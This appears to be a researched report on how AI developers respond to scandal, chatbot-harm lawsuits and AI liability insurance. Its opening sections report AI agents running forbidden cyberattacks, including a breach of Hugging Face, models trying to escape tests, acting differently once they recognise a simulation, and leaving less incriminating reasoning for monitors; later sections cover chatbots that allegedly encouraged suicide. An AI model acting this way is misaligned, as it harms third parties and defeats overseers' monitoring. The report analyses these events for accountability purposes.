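OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

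Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. The company also asked outside testers to keep cyber tests off the internet by default and to check that every task has a permitted solution. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

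Anthropic made some of its changes before the scandal. In April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. Bad publicity can't explain that work, but it may explain why the company extended live monitoring to tests after the scandal.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI visibly lost customers. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter when it disclosed the incidents, though more slowly, and Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to weaker models. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, six weeks after admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach. It acknowledged that the breach had required engineering work and delayed research.

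The pauses may have been aimed mainly at people other than customers. Nolan points out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and some people in the industry credited the letter with prompting the pauses. The European Commission later questioned both companies. A developer may therefore pay attention to a scandal even if it hardly affects sales.

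### Newer models in similar tests

Anthropic rebuilt the situation behind the malicious package as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet. Its doubts are reasonable, because Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

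The evidence on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than Sol did. Constantin (2026) reports that Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the AISI simulations.

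Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding work, while AISI simulated cyber tests with the filters that block attacks turned off. Astra may therefore be safer in ordinary use and more dangerous in the kind of situation that caused the scandal. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could weaken the monitoring OpenAI expanded after the breach.

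| Incident | Measured or reported cost | Time to first correction | Did the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard error, February 2023 | Alphabet shares down 7.7% in a day; recovered in about two months | No public product to correct | Google's AI products made other prominent errors |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Alphabet shares down 4.4% in a day; recovered in three weeks | Days to suspend, six months to restore | Feature returned with limits |
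| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No visible loss of users | Three days | Update stayed withdrawn; older GPT-4o returned after protests |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | A delayed government deal, by Wired's account | 16 hours | Grok caused another scandal within six months |
| Grok's sexualized images, early 2026 | Temporary blocks in three countries | More than a week for the first limit | Reporters still obtained such images |
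| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two-week pause in some training | Eight days from entry to alert | Mixed results for the next model |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test, July 2026 | Several weeks' pause in some training | Three days from first action to shutdown | Lower but substantial rates in newer models |

### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Anthropic found its own incidents largely because a competitor, OpenAI, had disclosed one. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. One incident had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January, which it discovered only in August.

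OpenAI's embarrassment therefore exposed failures that no customer had detected. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and reported finding no other case as severe. But Casar's letter also criticized the company over what it had disclosed. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, so fear of publicity can discourage a company from looking for hidden harm.

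Outside investigators can reduce that temptation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with the research group Redwood Research and later signed an agreement to examine Anthropic's. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and records from outside the period of the known incidents, so it could find failures that the company's own searches missed.

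## Lawsuits over chatbot harm

People harmed by an AI product can sue its developer for compensation, even if they never bought the product. They can also use the lawsuit to demand internal records that the developer might prefer not to search. Most suits over chatbot harm combine several legal claims.

In a product defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Under strict liability, the maker can be liable no matter how careful it was. A negligence claim requires the plaintiff to show that the company had a duty to take reasonable precautions, failed to take them and so caused the harm. A wrongful death claim lets a family recover its losses when someone's wrongful act kills a relative, and usually requires proving negligence or a defect. A deceptive trade practices claim alleges that a company misled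 its customers. State attorneys general can bring these claims, often without proving that the deception injured a particular person.

In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

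The ruling established that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, but the award was too small to change much on its own. If one misled customer in a hundred brought such a case, the airline would pay about C$8 per misled customer, far less than the C$650 discount it withheld from each. Death and injury cases involve much more money but are much harder to prove.

### What a Florida court allowed

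Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, that its characters had sexual conversations with him, and that one of them urged him to "come home" moments before his death.

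The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it proceed in her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21. A judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage, so Conway decided only that Garcia would have a legal case if she could prove them.

Garcia's product liability claims depended on whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and one had rejected a product claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But Conway cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated that app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed. Garcia alleged defects of this kind, complaining that Character.AI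 did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from such defects, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

The line between a product's design and its content is easy to draw for a missing age check but harder for a chatbot's replies, because developers shape those through training. If a model tends to agree with a user in despair, a court could treat that tendency as a design choice or as the content of a conversation. Conway did not have to decide which, so it remains unclear whether product liability law covers sycophancy.

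Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at this stage of the case. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

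The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), it urged Conway to let an appeals court consider the question immediately, because uncertainty could discourage lawful expression. The comparison with other media is partly persuasive because a user may read a chatbot's story much as he would a novel. But a game's writers choose its dialogue before release, whereas nobody at Character.AI wrote the replies Sewell received. No appeals court had resolved the question by the time the case settled.

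On negligence, Conway agreed with the company that Sewell was not in its custody. Custody is one way a defendant can become responsible for preventing a suicide. But she found that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, which gave it a duty to reduce that risk. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia and she was not present.

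Google could also be liable for supplying a component of the app and for helping its maker. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had studied the dangers of the underlying technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Google denied that it knew of any wrongdoing or substantially assisted it. Suing Google as well mattered for deterrence because Google could pay an award that would bankrupt a start-up.

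Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character Technologies' founders, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left and started the company, she said, to get around those policies. In August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders, leaving what she called a shell of a company. If she is right, Google's caution had little effect on what reached the public, and Google later gained from technology that a less cautious competitor had released.

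*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the order would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and they did. But the order left the main factual questions for later. Garcia still had to prove that the design was defective and caused her son's death.

### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

No jury heard that evidence. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. Dismissals followed in October 2026, with no ruling on who was at fault.

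The company still faced legal trouble after the settlements. Kentucky had also sued it, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one of them, Noam Shazeer, has since moved to OpenAI.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in the US on October 12, 2026 (Character.AI Team, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company's figures suggest that the operational problems were by far the largest.

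Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays financial figures from an account by the website 404 Media of the chief executive's sworn declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At these costs, it would have lost about $4.2 million even in its best month, before legal fees. In 2024, computing alone had cost $13.8 million a month.

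The same figures give a rough upper limit on the company's legal bills. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, so if revenue was no higher than its earlier peak, everything other than computing and staff cost at most about $4.8 million a month. Legal fees were only part of that, although the calculation may miss settlements paid at other times. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, likewise reports that the company believed legal costs contributed to its financial problems but that its business was unsustainable even without them.

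Lawsuits could also have hurt the company by scaring off investors, who had kept other unprofitable AI companies in business, but no figure measures this effect. In November 2025, the company stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, which reduced its audience. But it had said that fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, so the loss of revenue was probably modest unless many minors had lied about their age.

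A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company, and people with unresolved claims then have to compete with its other creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The company announced its auction results on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company held.

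Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two buyers would therefore pay $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the debts. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Google's deal two years earlier had been worth about fifty times both bids combined, but that money was not available in the company to compensate injured users.

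The app will probably outlast the company that made it. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep operating it with its existing models and adult accounts. A buyer in such a sale usually takes the assets free of earlier claims. The company says it will not transfer minors' accounts. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

In October, state attorneys general told the court that any sale of Character.AI must address child safety, privacy and chatbots that pose as doctors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The judge was ready to overrule objections from 40 of them to the bidding rules (Rijo (2026), *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The draft sale contract then omitted all nine of their conditions on user data (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A judge can still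 add terms when approving the sale, but a bankruptcy court's main job is to get creditors paid.

### Families against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, a much larger defendant, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

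The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into about a week so that it could launch ahead of Google, a claim that bears directly on Hendrycks's argument. In an amended complaint that October, they added that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. If a court accepted these allegations, they would link a specific death to competitive haste. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that the company did not cut corners on safety before the launch.

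OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. The company has a reasonable point that selected messages can mislead. But a ban in the terms does little to stop a teenager in crisis, and a company that expects the ban to work as a legal defense has less reason to improve the model.

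Many more suits followed, including seven on one day in November 2025. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct people toward real-world support. California has since coordinated many of the cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. In such a proceeding, one judge handles shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each plaintiff must still prove an individual injury.

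Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, expects three suits from that October to join the coordinated claims. In one, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are adults who allege that months of conversation caused their psychosis. The group says the coordinated claims concern the design and release of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT before any jury had considered it.

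### States as plaintiffs

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). More than 20 suits were then pending against the company. Personal liability could deter an executive who would treat a fine on the company as a business expense, but Florida would first have to show that Altman was personally responsible.

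Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on October 14. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better evidence of one coordinated campaign than of eight independent judgments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while repeatedly releasing models with too little testing. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

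A deception claim avoids some of the difficulty of showing what caused a death, because a state can compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company knew. Such claims could encourage safer products, but OpenAI could also reduce its legal risk by making more modest statements about ChatGPT without changing it.

The states also cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These claims extend the lawsuits beyond harm to users. Hugging Face can measure its own losses, but a state may be the only plaintiff willing to sue over a dangerous test that injured nobody in particular.

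No court had ruled on these October claims by the end of that month, and none had yet found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

### What changed for minors and users in crisis

Character.AI and OpenAI made real changes while these suits were pending. The timing suggests a connection, but the companies were usually under other pressures too.

| Date | Lawsuits | Product changes | Other pressure |
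|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | None by Garcia yet | Character.AI's app loses its rating for ages 12 and up | None clearly linked |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups, reminders after an hour's use and changes for minors | National press coverage |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
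| March 2025 | *Garcia* pending | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports | Earlier state investigation continues |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls and better help in a crisis | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | ChatGPT's parental controls begin; OpenAI announces age prediction | Federal inquiry and Senate hearing |
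| October–November 2025 | Seven new suits against OpenAI | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | California enacts a companion-chatbot law; senators propose a ban for minors |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | ChatGPT begins predicting users' ages | California's law takes effect |
| June–October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | No comparable change clearly linked to these suits | State objections to Character.AI's sale |

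Character.AI made the most drastic change. It first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then barred them from it entirely, leaving them with features such as making videos and stories. It also began checking ages more actively. These changes went further than a warning because they took the product at the center of the lawsuits away from the group most likely to sue.

ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn off certain features. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. These controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts the link. Age prediction reaches more people because it estimates from users' behavior whether they are under 18 and applies stricter protections if so. It will sometimes mistake a child for an adult, or restrict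 an adult, who then has to prove their age.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Character.AI's age rating changed before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit did not cause the change unless the company already expected a claim. Character.AI announced its first package of protections on the day she sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. Neither company could have designed those features in a day, so the lawsuits may have affected the announcements more than the engineering, although lawyers and reporters often contact a company before a suit becomes public.

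OpenAI's response to the Raines is still good evidence that their case, or the press coverage of it, mattered. The company wrote that recent heartbreaking cases had led it to explain its plans sooner. It also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which was a central complaint in the suit. It released the parental controls about five weeks later.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about their companion chatbots. Garcia (2025) and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee on September 16. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction hours before the hearing, and the timing suggests the hearing at least hastened the announcement.

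Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chat for minors to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. A defendant might omit them to avoid appearing to admit fault, although federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove an earlier defect. The timing also supports the company's explanation. Garcia had sued a year before the company announced the ban, whereas California had enacted its law two weeks before the announcement and senators had proposed a nationwide ban the day before.

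In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training them to avoid romance and self-harm when talking with teenagers. Meta faced no comparable lawsuit over a chatbot death at the time, so press coverage and political attention were evidently enough to make it act.

But the lawsuits also produced much of that attention. Garcia and the Raines made their children's conversations public in their complaints, which gave reporters and senators something specific to ask about. Garcia also supported California's law. If neither family had sued, the hearing and the law might have come later or been weaker. The suits probably caused the changes largely through publicity and politics, with the companies' fear of damages playing a smaller part that nobody can measure from outside.

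The changes mostly concern minors, partly because a child's death creates sympathy across political parties and companies can at least try to check users' ages. Adults who may develop delusions are harder to identify as a group. OpenAI did retrain ChatGPT in 2025 to respond better to signs of psychosis and emotional dependence, but it was also under pressure from users over sycophancy.

### How strongly lawsuits deter

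A final verdict comes years after a death. Sewell's mother waited about 15 months after his death for a ruling that only let her lawsuit continue, and almost two years for a settlement. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it as the default model 15 months later. In that time, a developer can win hundreds of millions of users with a product and then move them to its successor. The prospect of a verdict can still influence the next model, but only if its designers expect the verdict to be costly.

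Confidential settlements make the cost of these lawsuits hard to estimate. Character.AI and Google know what they paid, so the payment may influence them, but rivals don't know the amount or which design features a jury would have condemned. Families have good reasons to settle, including protecting their privacy and avoiding the strain of a trial, but other developers learn less from a settlement than from a public judgment.

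Causation is the plaintiffs' hardest problem. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. By late 2025, the number of weekly ChatGPT users equaled about a tenth of the world's population. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users were typical, about 70,000 weekly users would still die by suicide each year. The fact that someone confided in ChatGPT before dying is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the death. ChatGPT may still be harmful, and even a small effect on so many people would mean many deaths.

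Conversation records make individual cases easier to investigate because a court can read what the chatbot said as someone's condition worsened. Courts can rarely do this with a friend's advice. The records may also help the defense. OpenAI, for example, has counted the times its chatbot urged Adam to seek help. But the records cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Payouts may be small for the richest companies even if plaintiffs win. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each of 30 death and injury cases, to use invented figures, the $300 million total would equal about eight days of the roughly $13 billion in revenue it reportedly expected for 2025. A jury could award far more, and the cost would rise with the number of suits. But on these numbers, a company could afford to pay if it thought rushing would win it a lasting lead.

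Other developers' behavior suggests that deterrence was limited. In July 2025, two months after Conway's order, xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious companion character, in an app that Apple's store rated suitable for 12-year-olds. xAI could have known about *Garcia* by then, so it either thought a lawsuit unlikely or considered the extra users worth the risk.

Many harms will never lead to a lawsuit. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologize. A friend who never gets an apology cannot know that a chatbot contributed, and could not sue over it anyway. People who slowly become dependent on a chatbot may not regard themselves as injured. Private lawsuits therefore pressure companies mainly to prevent harms that are severe, sudden and well recorded.

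State lawsuits could cover some harms that private lawsuits miss, because a state can add up violations that are too small for anyone to sue over individually. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so 100,000 violations could in principle cost $1 billion. A penalty that size would far exceed an ordinary settlement, but a court would first have to find that OpenAI had misled people and decide what counts as one violation.

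## How insurers price AI risk

Lawsuits can take years, but a company with liability insurance pays for its legal risk in advance. An insurer can therefore encourage safety before anyone is hurt, by charging less to customers who take precautions or refusing to cover those who don't. US property insurers did this when electricity brought new fire hazards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and how its mark became a practical requirement for insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which hopes to repeat that history by selling AI insurance.

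An insurer can instead exclude AI from a policy, which then does not pay for harm that AI causes. Careful and reckless users lose the same coverage, and neither can regain it by adding safeguards. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and argues that most of the US market is moving that way. The study recommends independent verification of AI systems and was funded by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verification.

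### What the standard exclusions remove

Commercial general liability insurance is the basic policy that protects an American business against outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Many insurers build these policies from forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add any of three standard exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. Under the broadest, CG 40 47, the policy no longer pays for bodily injuries, damaged property, or libel and similar claims if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from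 the separate coverage for products and completed work.

If a furniture maker's chatbot told a customer that a shelf could hold twice its real limit and the shelf fell on someone, CG 40 47 would probably remove coverage for the injury, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot falsely accused a competitor of fraud, either form could leave the company without coverage for the libel suit.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable but point out that it covers both programs that only draft text and agents that take actions such as moving money. The only test in CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is whether the injury arose out of generative AI, regardless of whose AI it was, so a business might lose coverage because of a tool its supplier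 used.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's wording, which Allen quotes, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A plaintiff could therefore endanger a company's coverage just by mentioning AI in a complaint. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for policies that protect company directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans.

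### Permission to exclude and actual use

More than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to Allen. Approval allows an insurer to use the exclusions but does not require it to. AIG, for example, obtained approval and said it had no current plans to use them.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These records count insurers' filings, not policies as the headline suggests, and one filing could apply to thousands of customers or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusion forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that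 most insurers were still silent on AI.

Insurers also have a commercial reason to hesitate before excluding AI risks, because a business that uses AI every day may switch to an insurer that still covers them.

### What "arising out of" means

Lawyers disagree about how closely a claim must be connected to AI for an exclusion to apply. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that courts read "arising out of" broadly, so a loose causal connection may be enough. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, argues that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and that they have upheld coverage when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.

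*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire run of defective parts, leading to thousands of identical claims. The insurer could argue that a working inspection would have stopped the parts, and the manufacturer could answer that another machine caused the defect. They could also dispute whether the system is generative AI, since a verdict of "pass" is arguably a response but hardly counts as content.

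In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected to broad AI exclusions in insurance policies. He said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and noted "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI adds to an existing risk, its effect will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

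Marsh is paid to arrange coverage, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. Its objection to exclusions is still persuasive for businesses whose ordinary software now contains AI. The shortage of claims is a weaker argument against exclusions, because it also makes the risk hard for insurers to price.

### Policies written for AI

There is a small market for coverage designed for AI. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

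AIUC's policy is the clearest example of insurance with safety conditions. It covers up to $50 million per customer and requires certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test the customer's AI agent every quarter, and the agent must meet set benchmarks. To reduce false answers, the standard prescribes safeguards such as filters that check whether an answer is supported by its sources. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that some buyers ask suppliers to meet, does not mention false answers.

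That comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC. The company has reason to want tests that predict losses, since claims cost money, but as a young insurer it also needs customers and may not want to fail many of them. Its pass rates and claims would be better evidence than the text of its standard.

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay the customer if a particular AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate. This gives Munich Re a direct stake in how the system performs in use, though the policy protects the customer's business more than it protects other people the system might harm.

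Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, covers AI underperformance, false answers and regulatory violations up to $25 million. AXA XL added generative AI coverage to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A business that only uses ChatGPT does not qualify, although it may have the least ability to inspect the model.

In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell gave smaller businesses another option, a policy covering harm by AI agents (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. That is less than half of Armilla's maximum payout on one claim, so Harbor would need other insurers' money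 to offer large limits. Harbor also has no record yet of preventing harm this way.

The number of customers is unclear. Allen names one AIUC policyholder, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies are in force, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance.

### A safeguard and its discount

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that can show whether a discount is large enough to pay for a safeguard. Without its adjustments for the type of system, the industry and the danger of many customers having losses at once, it becomes:

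premium = average cost of a failure × chance of failure × amount of use / (1 − margin)

If a customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year, and one in 100,000 leads to a claim averaging $6,000, the insurer can expect to pay $60,000 a year in claims. If the insurer keeps 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, the premium is $100,000.

If a better monitor costs $28,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of losses by halving the number of claims, it is worth buying for society as a whole. Whether the customer buys it depends on the premium discount. AI insurers have not published comparable discounts, but Trout and colleagues give maximums of 25% for good security in cyber insurance and about 40% for good safety reports in nuclear insurance.

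| Discount applied to the AI policy | Annual saving | Saving minus the monitor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the cyber maximum | $25,000 | −$3,000 |
| 40%, the nuclear maximum | $40,000 | +$12,000 |
| 50%, if the premium fell in line with claims | $50,000 | +$22,000 |

The cyber discount is slightly less than the cost of the monitor. The monitor alone would probably earn a smaller discount, because cyber insurers give the full 25% for a set of precautions that includes secure logins and backups. A policyholder might still buy the monitor to avoid losses that the policy doesn't cover, such as lost business from angry customers.

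Human oversight is harder to finance through premium discounts. If an employee who approves an agent's actions costs $80,000 a year, a 25% discount would cover that cost only on a premium of at least $320,000, which is near the top of the published range.

A condition of coverage can be a much stronger incentive than a discount. If the insurer won't sell the policy without the monitor, the customer has to weigh $28,000 against going uninsured. But this works only if competitors don't sell the same coverage without the condition. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen discusses, concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve security because they competed on price and breadth of coverage and enforced their requirements inconsistently.

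### Why a safer model earns little discount

An insurer needs evidence that a safer model leads to fewer claims before it can charge less to cover that model's use. Past losses offer little guidance. Allen lists payments ranging from about C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

Even a large insurer would need a long time to tell from claims which of two AI models is safer, and the developers would probably have replaced both by then. If one customer in 100 makes a claim each year and a safer model reduces this by a quarter, the insurer would need about 22,000 customers on each model for a year to have a good chance of confirming the difference. This estimate comes from a standard statistical calculation.

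Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests in place of missing loss records. Unlike claims, which involve past systems, tests can assess the system a customer is using now. But models can behave differently when they recognize a test, as some of Anthropic's did in simulations, so a good score may not mean fewer accidents. Insurers also cannot inspect models that developers offer only to selected users. Allen cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

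Insurers usually spread independent risks across many customers, but three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use. One faulty model could therefore cause thousands of customers to claim at once. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures in the underlying model, including false answers and outages. This would protect insurers from ruin but give them much less financial reason to care which model is safer. Insurers would still have reason to reward customers for adding filters and permissions around the model.

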